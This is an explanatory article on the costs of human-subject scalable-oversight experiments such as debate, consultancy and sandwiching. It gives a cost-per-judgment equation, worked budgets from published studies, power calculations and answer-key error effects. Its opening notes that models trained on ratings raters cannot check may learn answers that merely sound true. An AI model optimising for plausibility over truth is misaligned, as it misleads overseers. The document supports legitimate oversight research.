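# Cost per judgment and budgeting for human-subject oversight experiments

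## What an oversight experiment measures and what it pays for

In a human-subject oversight experiment, researchers pay people to decide which answer to a question is right when the AI system or human expert defending an answer knows more than they do. The researchers know the correct answer, vary the kind of help people get, and record how often people choose correctly. These experiments are part of research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor cannot check alone. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experiments. A reader who does not understand the science cannot give the system useful feedback on the report. This matters because developers tune language models partly on human ratings of their outputs. If raters cannot tell a true answer from a false but plausible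 one, the training rewards answers that merely sound true.

Researchers can't tell whether a new oversight method has worked if nobody can check the answers. Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this in 2021, called sandwiching, and Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. In sandwiching, researchers pick a task on which a model beats ordinary people but falls short of experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers with the model's help but without the experts, who only mark the results at the end. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design by using questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to mark the results. The ground truth is the answer that researchers treat as correct when they score people.

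### One trial

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) based their trials on old science-fiction stories. One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. Answer A was that he wanted scapegoats for his own plans, and answer B was that he wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans. The judge, the participant who had to decide, had not read the story and began at 50% for each answer. Two human debaters had read it, and each defended one answer with short quotations that the software verified as genuine.

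Debater B quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% for B and asked A to explain some unexplained details, including the role of an ambulance. A's reply brought the judge back to 60% for A. In the third round, A quoted a passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car for others to find. The judge noticed that B had not contested this evidence and correctly ended the session at 99% for A.

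A protocol is the procedure by which a judge gets help. The protocol here is debate, in which two experts or models argue for opposing answers before a judge. The expertise gap is the difference in knowledge or skill between the judge and the debaters. Michael and colleagues created this gap by hiding the story from the judge. The stories are fiction, so outside knowledge hardly helps, and in 91% of debates the judge's opening estimate was between 45% and 55%. Other researchers use an existing gap in knowledge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited non-experts to judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments.

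Michael and colleagues compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant therefore scores 50%, the same as guessing. On the Pashkov question, a consultant argued for the wrong answer and the judge did not find the right one. The researchers chose the two transcripts as interesting examples, so the pair illustrates the method but is not evidence for it.

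In open consultancy, the expert argues for the answer it believes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, prefer this version for some purposes because it is closer to real use, where people know that a system is usually right and may defer to it too readily. Open consultancy also changes the accuracy a judge has to beat. The model in their first study answered 75% of the questions correctly, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 75%. An accuracy of 70% would be poor there, though respectable in ordinary consultancy.

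### What the researchers count and compare

The unit of an oversight experiment is the judgment, which is one person's recorded verdict on one question under one protocol. The Pashkov debate had three rounds and three participants and yielded one judgment. Michael and colleagues collected 154 judgments of debates between humans and 96 of human consultancies. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies, and this ten-point gap is the study's main result.

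Researchers often also want to know how accurate people are without help, and measuring that takes additional judgments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of hidden story with AI debaters. Human judges were 88% accurate with debate and 78% with consultancy. The team collected another 480 judgments to measure accuracy without a transcript, which was about 60%. Carro and colleagues avoided a separate group by asking each person for an answer before and after the debate; accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%.

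An experiment can collect many more judgments than it has judges. Carro and colleagues analyzed 507 human decisions and let each participant see only one debate, to prevent carryover between debates. Khan and colleagues got 953 judgments in their main test from 21 judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which compared debate and consultancy on claims about COVID-19, averaged 8.8 debates per participant. Using the same judges repeatedly spreads the cost of finding and training them over more judgments, but it makes those judgments less informative about judges in general, because people differ in skill. In the study by Michael and colleagues, for example, the two best judges were right in all 36 of the human debates they judged between them.

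### Where the money goes

Judges' time is the obvious expense, and Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours. The protocol affects how long a judgment takes, since a judge who can keep asking questions will often do so. In the study by Michael and colleagues, human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and human consultancies 4.0, even though each extra round slightly lowered the judge's score. The score did not affect judges' hourly pay.

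Debate experiments must also pay for the arguments. Michael and colleagues used 19 people as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Because debaters must read the whole story before writing, two or three people read each story and then argued several questions about it before different judges. With AI debaters, researchers pay for model inference, the computation that produces each argument, instead of wages. The cost depends on how much computation they use per argument. In their main human test, Khan and colleagues generated 16 candidates for an argument and used another model to select the most persuasive.

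An experiment also needs questions, and both hidden-story studies took theirs from *QuALITY*, a public dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) had already paid to build. Writers read a full text and wrote ten questions about it. Five people tried each question with only 45 seconds of access to the text, and three or five more answered it after reading everything. Of 7,620 questions, 6,737 passed the checks, and about half of those were hard, meaning that most of the time-limited readers got them wrong. Later researchers can use this work for free, which helps explain why they so often return to the same stories. A team that wants another subject must write and check its own questions, as Carro and colleagues did for their 100 pairs of statements.

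Researchers pay for screening and training time that may not add any data to the results. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 judges, trained them and kept 21. Only 953 of the 6,476 human judgments they gathered, about one in seven, were in the main test. Many of the others went into training or trying out versions of the experiment. In each of their two tasks, Bowman and colleagues dropped the answers of one of the five participants, who did so well without the model that there was no expertise gap left to study.

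Platforms and vendors charge fees for finding and paying participants, and some also qualify and train them. Bowman and colleagues left qualification, training and payment to Surge AI, a data-labeling company. Recchia and colleagues recruited through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, and set their own entry conditions, including an approval rate of at least 97% on earlier work.

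Papers seldom report the cost of researchers' time. Michael and colleagues mention that nearly a year passed between their first pilots and their final results, and six of their 19 participants were members of the research team. Researchers' salaries usually come from another budget, so the usual measure for comparing studies excludes them. This measure, the cost per usable judgment, is all spending on participants, fees, screening and training, divided by the number of judgments that enter the analysis.

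### How far to trust a difference

Suppose that judges get 80 of 100 judgments right under debate, and other judges get 70 of 100 right under consultancy. If the researchers repeated the study with new judges and new questions of the same kind, they would not get exactly 80 and 70 again. The standard error is the typical size of this chance variation. For 80 correct out of 100, it is 4 percentage points (the square root of 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), assuming each judgment is independent of the others.

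A 95% interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the result, here from 72% to 88%. If researchers computed such intervals in many studies, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. The interval for the difference between the protocols is wider, because chance affects both figures. The observed difference is 10 points with a standard error of about 6, so its interval runs from roughly 2 points in favor of consultancy to 22 in favor of debate.

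A significance test gives the p-value, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two protocols were equally good. In the example, p is about 0.10. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so this difference is not significant. The protocols may still differ, since the interval includes a 20-point advantage for debate. Michael and colleagues also found a difference of about ten points, but theirs was significant (p = 0.04), with 250 judgments instead of 200 and somewhat higher accuracies.

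Power is the probability that a study finds a significant difference when a true difference of a stated size exists. If the true accuracies were 80% for debate and 70% for consultancy, a study with 100 judgments per protocol would have a power of about 37%, so it would miss this useful improvement more often than it detected it. Researchers can also fix the power, usually at 80%, and calculate the smallest true difference that the study would detect that often, called the minimum detectable difference. With 100 judgments per protocol and consultancy at 70%, it is about 16 points, so debate would need a true accuracy of about 86%.

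Researchers should do this calculation before recruitment. Recchia and colleagues chose 192 participants because their power analysis gave 85% power to detect a small effect, defined as a difference of one-fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores spread). They planned to test whether people who had talked with the model would be more accurate than the model alone.

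Few budgets can cover large numbers of judgments, hard questions and well-prepared judges all at once. Precision is expensive because halving the standard error takes four times as many judgments. If a team with a fixed budget buys more judgments, it has less to spend on each one, and cheap judgments tend to come from short tasks and lightly trained people. The team can instead spend the money on harder questions, which are closer to the cases where people want oversight but require longer sessions and experts to settle the answers. It can also spend it on better judges, through screening, training and higher pay. Bowman and colleagues said they put the quality of the work ahead of its quantity, and collected answers to only 100 questions in each experiment. Carro and colleagues gathered verdicts from hundreds of people and limited each debater to 100 words a turn so that judges would keep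 paying attention.

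## The cost of one usable judgment

Once a study has ended, researchers can work out the cost per usable judgment from the bills. When they plan a study they have to predict it, and they can do so with an equation:

**c = [w × t × (1 + f) + b] ÷ (1 − x) + F ÷ m**

- **w** is hourly pay.
- **t** is the paid time, in hours, that everyone involved spends on one judgment.
- **f** is the platform's fee as a share of pay.
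- **b** is the cost of model inference and anything else that researchers buy for each judgment.
- **x** is the share of collected judgments that researchers discard.
- **F** is the cost of screening and training for each judge who stays in the study, including the money spent on people who did not stay.
- **m** is the number of usable judgments that each judge contributes.

The part in square brackets is the price of collecting one judgment. It is divided by 1 − x to account for discarded judgments. Researchers who discard a fifth of their judgments have to collect 1.25 for each one they keep, and those who discard half have to collect two. This calculation applies when a discarded judgment costs as much as a kept one, as it does when researchers pay for all completed work. The cost of screening is not divided by 1 − x because m already includes only usable judgments.

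Suppose a judge earns $18 an hour and takes 10 minutes per judgment, so each judgment costs $3 in pay. A platform fee of one-third of pay raises the cost to $4, and 50 cents of model inference raises it to $4.50. If the researchers discard a tenth of the judgments, each one they keep costs $5. Screening and training at $30 a judge, spread over 15 judgments, adds $2. The total is $7, so a team that budgeted only for judges' pay would have 43% of the money it needed.

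When participants earn different rates, w × t becomes the sum of each person's wage rate times their time worked. A judge who works half an hour at $20 an hour and two debaters who each work 45 minutes at $25 an hour cost $10 + $37.50 = $47.50 in wages.

Most of the dollar figures below use assumed wages because the aim is to compare how studies used people's time. Wage costs are proportional to the wage w, so readers who pay a different rate can rescale them.

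### Pay and platform fees

*SCRAPEBENCH* (Imperial, Slate and Kolt, 2026), a study outside oversight research, provides a simple example of a complete bill. It tested whether AI agents obey websites' rules against scraping, the automated copying of a site's content. For comparison, the team paid 180 people on Prolific to decide whether to scrape each of 15 websites. Participants received a flat $9 each, $1,620 in total, and Prolific charged another $540. The 2,700 decisions therefore cost $2,160, or 80 cents each. The team used Prolific's filters to find US residents whose primary language was English, and the bill has no separate item for screening.

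Prolific's fee in this 2026 bill was one-third of participant pay, or one-quarter of the total. A team that confused the two and set aside a third of a $2,160 budget for fees would have $1,440 left for participants and would recruit 160 people instead of 180.

The $9 payment also shows how hard it can be to state an hourly rate. Imperial and colleagues equate it with $12 an hour, which assumes a 45-minute session, but they also report that people took 20 to 40 minutes, which works out to between $13.50 and $27 an hour. Flat payments let researchers know the wage bill in advance but give slow participants less per hour, while under hourly pay the researchers bear the cost of slow work. The choice can also affect how carefully people judge, because only flat pay rewards speed.

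Fees are harder to separate when a vendor manages the participants. Bowman and colleagues report that Surge AI paid workers at least $20 an hour for active work. A client also has to pay the vendor's own charge on top of that wage, so a wage in a published paper is only a minimum for budgeting. A team planning a similar study needs a quote from the vendor.

Higher pay does not reliably buy more accurate judgments. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people on Prolific checked the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. In one experiment, participants could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got 80% right. On sentences where an AI fact-checker had low confidence, people working without AI help were 68.9% accurate with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due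 to chance. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% on the sentences that the AI had got wrong (p = 0.049), but this is weak evidence because the team made several comparisons. The bonus also slowed people down, so it increased the cost by raising both t and w. If half the participants had earned it, average pay would have been 1.5 times the hourly rate, before counting the slower work.

### Screening and reusing judges

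Screening becomes expensive when a study needs a particular kind of judge. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the researchers wanted equal numbers of people with mainstream and skeptical beliefs about COVID-19. They screened 650 people on Prolific in several stages and kept 68, about one in ten. Quality filtering left 448 debate and 448 consultancy sessions of about 11 minutes each, an average of 13.2 usable judgments per judge.

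Assume that judges earned $16 an hour, that the platform charged one-third of pay, and that screening cost $3 per person including fees. The cost of a judgment then has two parts:

- **The session:** $16 × 11/60 × 4/3 = $3.91.
- **Screening:** 650 × $3 ÷ 68 = $28.68 per judge, and $28.68 ÷ 13.2 = $2.18 per judgment.

One usable judgment costs $6.09 in total, and all 896 cost about $5,450. Screening accounts for 36% of this, even though the screening survey costs only $3 a person.

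The calculation leaves out model inference and discarded sessions, so it gives a minimum for the assumed wage. Inference would probably add little, because OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote only six short arguments for each debate and three for each consultancy. Even 20 cents a session would raise the total by only 3%. Discards could add more. If the researchers had thrown out one session in ten, the cost of a session would rise from $3.91 to $4.35.

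Reusing judges made this design affordable. If each person had made only one judgment, each judgment would have cost $32.59. Going from one judgment per judge to 13 saves about $26 per judgment, but doubling that to 26 saves only about $1.09 more. Researchers can't assume that everyone they screen will stay. The 68 judges averaged 6.6 consultancies each, which accounts for all 448. Participants averaged 8.8 debates, which suggests that only about 51 people took part in those.

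Once a team has found its judges, another session with one of them costs $3.91, because screening is already paid for. This is the right figure for deciding whether to extend a study with the same judges. The average cost of $6.09, which includes screening, is the right figure for planning a new study. If an extension needs new judges, the team has to pay for screening again.

Reusing judges can also change what a study measures. In the first wave of experiments by Jain and colleagues, individual participants without AI help were 75.1% accurate. In a later wave, participants from the same pool, who had more practice by then, were 82.7% accurate. Search results and quotations selected by an AI had improved accuracy on difficult sentences in an earlier wave, but they no longer made a significant difference. Researchers who keep experienced judges to save on training may therefore learn less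 about how a protocol works for newcomers.

The opposite design uses a new person for every judgment, as Carro and colleagues did in their debate study. This works best when almost anyone can take part and the instructions are short. At the assumed pay and fee, five minutes of instructions add $1.78 to the cost of each judgment when each person gives only one, and about 14 cents when each person gives 13.

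### Discarded judgments

The first wave of ratings collected by Jain and colleagues shows how much discarded work can cost. They paid 475 people by the hour to rate sentences without AI help. Participants averaged 42 ratings each at 25.2 an hour, or 2.4 minutes per rating. At the same assumed pay of $16 an hour plus a one-third fee, each rating cost 85 cents to collect.

The analysis used only the first 28 ratings from each participant, so that fast workers would not supply more of the data than slow ones. The researchers collected about 19,950 ratings (475 × 42) but used about 10,550 (5.5 for each of 1,918 sentences), discarding 47%. This raises the cost of a usable rating from 85 cents to $1.60, and the paid time from 2.4 minutes to 4.5.

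The limit was reasonable, but the team could have applied it while people were working. Ending each session at the 28th rating would have saved about $8,000 of an assumed $16,900 bill. The team would also have had to advertise shorter sessions or pay by the task, since people who signed up for an hour would have expected an hour's pay.

Slower ratings can offset the savings from a lower discard rate. In a later experiment, the same team showed people evidence that an AI had found, and used only sentences on which the AI had been less confident. Participants completed 14.8 ratings an hour. The researchers discarded about 29%, compared with 47% in the first wave, but a usable rating still cost about $2.04 at the same assumed pay because each rating took longer.

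The team also found that people spent longer on each sentence with every form of AI help. A researcher comparing protocols should therefore calculate c separately for each one. If help raises accuracy but slows people down, assisted judgments will cost more than the same number of unassisted ones, and the gain in accuracy may not be worth the extra cost.

When there are few judges, excluding one can discard a large share of the answers. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five people on each task and lost 20% of the answers. In their reading task, participants had five minutes to answer a question about a story. At the minimum pay of $20 an hour, each answer cost at most $1.67 in wages, or $2.08 for each one kept, before Surge AI's charge.

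The five-minute limit created the expertise gap and also saved money. Reading a whole story would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes, which costs $5 to $10 at the same rate. Michael et al. and Khan et al. avoided paying judges for this reading time by hiding the story from them.

Other small additions to a session also raise its cost and are easy to overlook. In the COVID-19 study, judges gave an answer and a confidence rating both before and after the session, and wrote a justification at the end. If one such item takes 30 seconds, it adds about 18 cents to the cost of a judgment at the assumed pay and fee, or $159 over 896 sessions. When judges question a model, a team paying by the hour also pays for the time they spend waiting for its replies.

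### Which judgments to count

The number of usable judgments in the equation depends on what the study is for. Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of judging time. Dividing that by all 6,476 human judgments gives an average of at least 9.3 minutes each. The average is higher if the reported hours exclude time spent on training judgments.

Reading the text probably took less than half of that time. The team limited each debate or consultancy transcript to 900 words, which takes under four minutes to read at an assumed 240 words a minute. Judges also had to weigh the arguments and explain their decisions, and in the interactive protocols they wrote questions too.

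This estimate assumes that judges earned $35 an hour, more than the crowd workers in the earlier examples because they needed more training. The wage bill is then at least $35,000, or $5.40 for each of the 6,476 judgments. Counting only the 953 judgments in the main test raises the cost to $37 per judgment and the paid time per judgment from nine minutes to 63.

A team that reused the finished protocol and software could expect to pay closer to $5.40. A team developing a new protocol with human judges should budget for some of the costs behind the $37, because it will have to pay for versions that do not work.

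Training was part of this cost. The team recruited people through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral. After a test phase, the team kept those who agreed most with one another and explained their answers best. Selecting people for correct answers would have been simpler but would have relied on ground truth, which a real overseer lacks. Measuring agreement requires several people to judge the same questions, and someone on the team has to read the explanations.

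Suppose each of the 30 recruits judged 24 training questions at $5.40 per question. Training would then cost about $3,890, or $185 for each of the 21 judges who stayed. The main test used an average of 45 judgments from each judge, so training would add about $4.10 to the cost of each judgment. Spreading the training cost over all the team's later experiments would reduce this to less than $1 per judgment. A long program of experiments can therefore justify training that would be too expensive for a single test.

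The supply of suitable questions limits how far a team can spread these costs. A judge who has seen a debate about a story already knows something about its plot, so Khan and colleagues gave each judge at most one question per story. This and their other requirements left 200 questions for the human experiments.

### Paying for the arguments

When people write the arguments, t includes the debaters' time as well as the judge's. A co-author of the study by Michael and colleagues has estimated that each human debate took about two hours of work in total across the three participants. At an assumed $20 an hour with no platform fee, a judgment costs $40. If the participants spent equal time, the two debaters account for about $27 of this. The 154 human debates would have cost about $6,200.

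Consultancy may have cost about as much as debate, even though it needs one expert instead of two. A debate involved three people for an average of 2.7 rounds, or 8.1 person-rounds of work, while a consultancy involved two people for an average of 4.0 rounds, or 8.0 person-rounds. If a person's work on a round took as long in either protocol, the judges' extra questions in consultancy offset the time saved by having one fewer expert.

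This comparison leaves out the time experts spend reading. An expert who reads a story for 30 minutes and argues about one question adds 30 minutes of reading time to that judgment. If the same expert argues about three questions with different judges, the reading adds only 10 minutes to each.

With AI debaters, the cost of the arguments moves from t to b. That cost ranges from a few cents to more than the judge's pay, depending on how many drafts the models write. Imperial and colleagues list the February 2026 price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, where a token is often a word or part of one. The stories used by Khan and colleagues have a median length of about 7,000 tokens. If writing an argument takes 8,000 input tokens, for the story and instructions, and 500 output tokens, one draft costs 5.25 cents. The six arguments in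 a three-round debate then cost about 32 cents at one draft each.

Khan and colleagues used far more drafts. They generated 48 for each argument to get 16 candidates, since some would be too long or too short, which came to 288 drafts for the six arguments in a debate. At the same prices, those drafts would cost about $15 if the provider charged in full for the story every time, or about $3.84 if it charged for the story only once per argument. Neither figure includes the cost of the model that scored the candidates. Both figures use 2026 prices for a model the team did not use, so they show what a similar design might cost now, not what the team paid.

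Several judges can read the same finished transcript, which spreads the cost of writing it. With ten judges, even the $15 debate adds only $1.50 to each judgment. Judges who ask their own questions can't share a transcript, because the models must write new replies in every session. A team that wants both highly selected arguments and live questioning has to pay for both in every session.

Inference can become the largest expense in a project even when each call is cheap. Imperial and colleagues spent $7,815.90 on 333,756 requests to AI models, or about 2.3 cents each, which was more than three times what they spent on human participants. They were mainly testing the models, so the ratio would differ in an oversight study, but software makes it easy to run thousands of calls before anyone adds up the cost.

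### The studies compared

The table lists the judgment costs in order. R marks a reported value, C a value calculated from reported ones, and A an assumption. The costs in the sixth column are all calculated, and those that use an assumed wage are estimates of what a similar study would cost at that wage.

| Study | Judgments counted | Paid time per judgment collected | Pay and platform fee | Share discarded | Cost per usable judgment | Largest part of the cost |
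|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imperial and colleagues, decisions about scraping | 2,700 (C) | 1.3–2.7 min (C) | $9 per session (R), fee one-third (C) | 0% (A) | $0.80 | Participants' pay, 75% |
| Jain and colleagues, first wave | about 10,550 (C) | 2.4 min (C) | $16 an hour, fee one-third (A) | 47% (C) | $1.60 | Kept ratings, 53%; discarded ones, 47% |
| Bowman and colleagues, timed reading | 800 (C) | up to 5 min (R) | $20 an hour minimum (R), vendor's charge left out | 20% (C) | up to $2.08 at the minimum wage | Participants' pay |
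| Khan and colleagues, all judgments | 6,476 (R) | at least 9.3 min (C) | $35 an hour (A), fee left out | 0% (A) | at least $5.40 | Judges' pay |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | 896 (R) | 11 min (R) | $16 an hour, fee one-third (A) | 0% (A) | $6.09 | Judges' pay, 48%; screening, 36% |
| Khan and colleagues, main test only | 953 (R) | at least 9.3 min (C) | $35 an hour (A), fee left out | 85% (C) | at least $37 | Judgments outside the main test, 85% |
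| Michael and colleagues, human debates | 154 (R) | about 120 min (one author's estimate) | $20 an hour (A), no fee | 0% (A) | $40 | Debaters' pay, about two-thirds if all worked equally long |

The highest cost in the table is 50 times the lowest, and differences in hourly pay explain little of this. Most of the assumed and reported wages are between $16 and $35 an hour, while paid time per judgment ranges from under three minutes to two hours. The order of the middle rows depends on the assumptions. For example, at $20 an hour instead of $35, the cost per judgment across all judgments in Khan and colleagues' study would fall to about $3.10.

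The cheap judgments, such as deciding whether to press a button or checking one sentence with a search engine, also take much less work than following a dispute about a story the judge has not read. A budget of $10,000 would buy about 6,250 ratings at $1.60 or 250 human debates at $40, but researchers could not use the ratings to test whether debate works. They can use the equation to find savings within a design that answers their question. In the COVID-19 study, the screening survey would be the obvious place to start, since halving its cost would save as much per judgment as cutting three minutes from every session. In a study with human debaters, a cheaper survey would hardly matter, and the team would save more by having each debater argue more questions about every story they read.

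## Expert time, correct answers and the difficulty of the questions

The cost equation has no separate term for writing questions. Writing them costs nothing when researchers reuse questions from QuALITY, but a team that needs new ones has to hire people who know the subject. It may need them to write the questions, check the correct answers, and take part in the sessions as debaters or judges.

Researchers pay once for each question to be written and checked. If this costs Q and k judges answer the question, it adds Q ÷ k to the cost of each judgment, and this amount is included in the equation's b. A $100 question adds $100 per judgment if one person judges it, and $5 if 20 people do. Debaters and judges are paid for every session, so their wages go into w × t.

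In the original sandwiching design, experts check the results after the sessions. Bowman and colleagues describe a research program that repeats this review for each new version of the oversight method. Suppose an expert charges $100 an hour and spends five minutes on each of 400 answers. One review then costs about $3,300, and ten cost about $33,000. Bowman and colleagues avoided this expense by relying on known answers, but this restricted them to questions with one definite answer and left them without experts of their own for comparison. For their exam questions, they had to use an earlier paper's guess that a panel of experts would score 90%.

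### The bill for QuALITY

Pang and colleagues put the cost of QuALITY at $9.10 per question, including what they spent on questions that failed the checks. The total for 6,737 questions is about $61,300, or $8.05 for each of the 7,620 that the writers produced. The team also published its pay rates, so readers can estimate how much went to each step.

The team hired 22 writers through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and most had degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. For each text, two writers wrote ten questions each. Writers earned bonuses for questions that were answerable but hard.

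Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, did the checking. In the timed check, which allowed 45 seconds per question, they earned $2.25 plus an average bonus of $1.03 for a batch of nine questions and a tenth that tested whether they were making an effort. That is 36 cents per answer, or $1.82 for the five answers to each of the nine questions.

In the untimed check, a worker read the whole text and answered all 20 questions about it in 50 to 60 minutes. The worker earned $6.50 plus an average bonus of $8.13, or 73 cents per question. Three workers checked each question in the training set and five checked each of the others. Across all questions, that averages 4.25 workers and $3.11 per question. Subtracting the cost of both checks from $8.05 leaves about $3.12 for writing and anything else the total includes.

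| Step | Average hourly pay | Estimated cost per question written | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and other costs | $21.05 (writers) | $3.12 | 39% |
| Timed check | just over $17 | $1.82 | 23% |
| Untimed check | $15.96 | $3.11 | 39% |

Checking therefore cost more than writing. About half of the accepted questions were hard, so if only the hard ones were useful, the cost per useful question was $18.25.

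More than half of an untimed checker's pay depended on agreeing with the majority of checkers, since the team had no independent answer key. Paying for agreement works for stories because careful readers are usually right. When Pang and colleagues gave a sample of questions to three new readers, the majority vote matched the key 93.5% of the time. People who don't know chemistry could easily agree on a wrong answer to a chemistry question, so the checkers for those questions have to be chemists.

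The price also depended on writing questions in large batches, because the writer and the checkers all have to read the text, and the cost of that reading was spread over 20 questions. If a team wanted only one question per story and reading took 25 minutes, the writer would cost about $11 and the untimed checkers about $30 at the same pay. With the same failure rates, an accepted question would cost $48 and a hard one $97, more than five times as much as in QuALITY.

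### Questions that need a specialist

The hourly rates in these studies range from about $16 to the $35 that Khan and colleagues paid their judges. These rates don't indicate what a chemist or a lawyer would charge, because the work required no technical training. A team planning to use specialists will need to get quotes for its own field.

Specialists wrote the questions in GPQA, a public set covering biology, physics and chemistry whose answers are hard to find online. Several of the researchers who ran the human debates about stories also co-authored the GPQA paper, and one of them has suggested using the set to study bigger expertise gaps.

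The cost of a question like this depends on how long specialists spend on it and how many attempts fail. Suppose a specialist takes an hour to write one, and two others take half an hour each to answer it independently. Three people from outside the field, paid $20 an hour, then spend half an hour each trying to answer it with a search engine, to confirm the gap between specialists and non-specialists. If half the questions fail a check, the cost of each accepted question doubles. The table shows the resulting cost at three hourly rates for specialists. Its figures are based on these assumptions, not on GPQA's accounts.

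| Specialist's hourly rate | Cost per accepted question | Added to each judgment with 5 judges | Added to each judgment with 20 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $260 | $52 | $13 |
| $100 | $460 | $92 | $23 |
| $150 | $660 | $132 | $33 |

A budget of $10,000 would buy about 1,640 judgments at the $6.09 each estimated for the COVID-19 study. If a team instead wrote its own questions at $460 each and had ten people judge each question in half-hour sessions, each judgment would cost about $57. That includes $10.67 for the session, at $16 an hour plus a one-third platform fee, and $46 for a tenth of the question. The same $10,000 would then buy about 176 judgments of 18 questions, with four-fifths of the money spent on writing the questions. Using 20 judges per question would raise the number of judgments to almost 300 but cut the number of questions to 15. A result from so few questions may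 depend heavily on which ones the team wrote.

Specialists cost even more as debaters. Michael and colleagues recruited most of their debaters for skill in arguing, and the debaters could learn all they needed about the subject by spending half an hour with a story. A debate about chemistry needs people who can argue and already know chemistry. If the two debaters work for a total of 80 minutes at $100 an hour, and the judge works for 40 minutes at $20 an hour, the wages for one judgment rise from $40 to about $147. Using AI debaters avoids this expense if they know enough chemistry.

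### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a carefully checked answer key contains mistakes. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every untimed checker had answered correctly. After each session, they showed the debaters, who had read the story, the official answer and asked how correct it was. Debaters rated about 10% of the answers as completely arguable and another 3% as probably or definitely wrong. The researchers concluded that even an ideal judge would match the key only about 92.5% of the time. They added that the ceiling could be higher, because people can sometimes guess which answer the question writer intended.

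Mistakes in the key make protocols look more alike. If a judge finds the true answer with probability a, and the key marks the wrong one of two answers with probability e, the judge's expected score is

**a × (1 − e) + (1 − a) × e**

The second term covers judges who are wrong but agree with a wrong key. The measured difference between two protocols is the true difference multiplied by 1 − 2e. If e is 7.5%, judges whose true accuracy is 90% under debate and 80% under consultancy would score 84% and 75.5%, a difference of 8.5 points instead of ten. The formula assumes that mistakes in the key are equally common under both protocols and unrelated to how hard a question is for the judge.

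A team can make up for this by collecting more judgments, but it needs about 38% more to detect the smaller difference equally well (1 ÷ 0.85² = 1.38). In a study with 250 judgments at $40 each, that is 96 extra judgments, or about $3,840. The same money would pay for 480 more half-hour checks at $16 an hour. Removing doubtful questions before the sessions is therefore likely to be cheaper when debates are expensive, though buying more judgments may be cheaper when each costs a dollar or two.

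Strict checking can also make the questions less realistic. People want oversight most on questions where experts disagree or the evidence is incomplete, and requiring every checker to agree removes those questions. Researchers can then measure accuracy cleanly on questions with undisputed answers, but have to argue separately that the protocol would help with the questions they removed.

### When the stories run out

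Michael and colleagues, like Khan and colleagues, let each person judge only one question per story. QuALITY contains 285 stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books, but the correct answers are public for only 204 of them. A single judge can therefore give at most 204 judgments, whatever the budget.

Khan and colleagues had 200 questions for human judges, which is close to that limit. They kept a question only if every untimed checker answered it correctly and found it unambiguous, and fewer than half of the timed checkers answered it correctly. They also required that the answer depend on more than a sentence or two, and reviewed the remaining questions by hand. The 204 stories have 1,929 hard questions, so the team could use only about one in ten. Model judges retain nothing from earlier sessions, so the team allowed them up to five questions per story.

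The seven trial experiments with human judges used up 144 questions, about three times as many as the 47 in the main test. Each of the 21 judges in the main test received the same 47 questions, so the team could collect at most 987 judgments, and it collected 953. Offering the judges more money or time could have added only 34.

To collect more judgments, a team in this position has to find new judges or new questions. Training a new judge costs $185 by the earlier estimate. If the judge answers all 47 questions at $5.40 each in wages, the total comes to $9.34 per judgment. A new hard question would cost about $97 at QuALITY's pay rates and would yield 21 judgments from the existing judges, at $10.02 each including wages. These costs are close enough that the choice can depend on whether the study is shorter of judges or questions. With only 47 questions, most teams would do better to buy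 questions.

### Knowing a story and having a skill

A co-author of the study by Michael and colleagues has defended its small expertise gap as a logistical necessity. The researchers had to create a new gap every time someone judged a new question, which was feasible with stories that take about 30 minutes to read. The co-author expects debate to help more when the gap is larger.

The arithmetic supports the point about logistics. Two debaters who each read for 30 minutes at $20 an hour cost $20, or $6.67 per judgment if they argue about three questions. If the text took eight hours to read, each judgment would cost $107. AI debaters would remove this cost, but people would still have to write and check the questions. At QuALITY's rates, one writer and three checkers would cost about $550 just to read the longer text, compared with $34 for a half-hour story.

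This explains why the gap is small, but it does not show that the results apply to larger gaps or to different kinds. Judges in these studies lack only information, so once a debater quotes the decisive passage, they can understand it as well as the debater does. Someone who can't follow a mathematical proof would not see the error even when shown the faulty line. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how their result would carry over to larger gaps in knowledge or to differences in reasoning skill.

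Verified quotations add to the difference. Khan and colleagues warn that if software did not check the quotations, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. This check costs almost nothing, but deciding whether a scientific paper supports a debater's claim can take an expert, whom the team would have to pay for every session.

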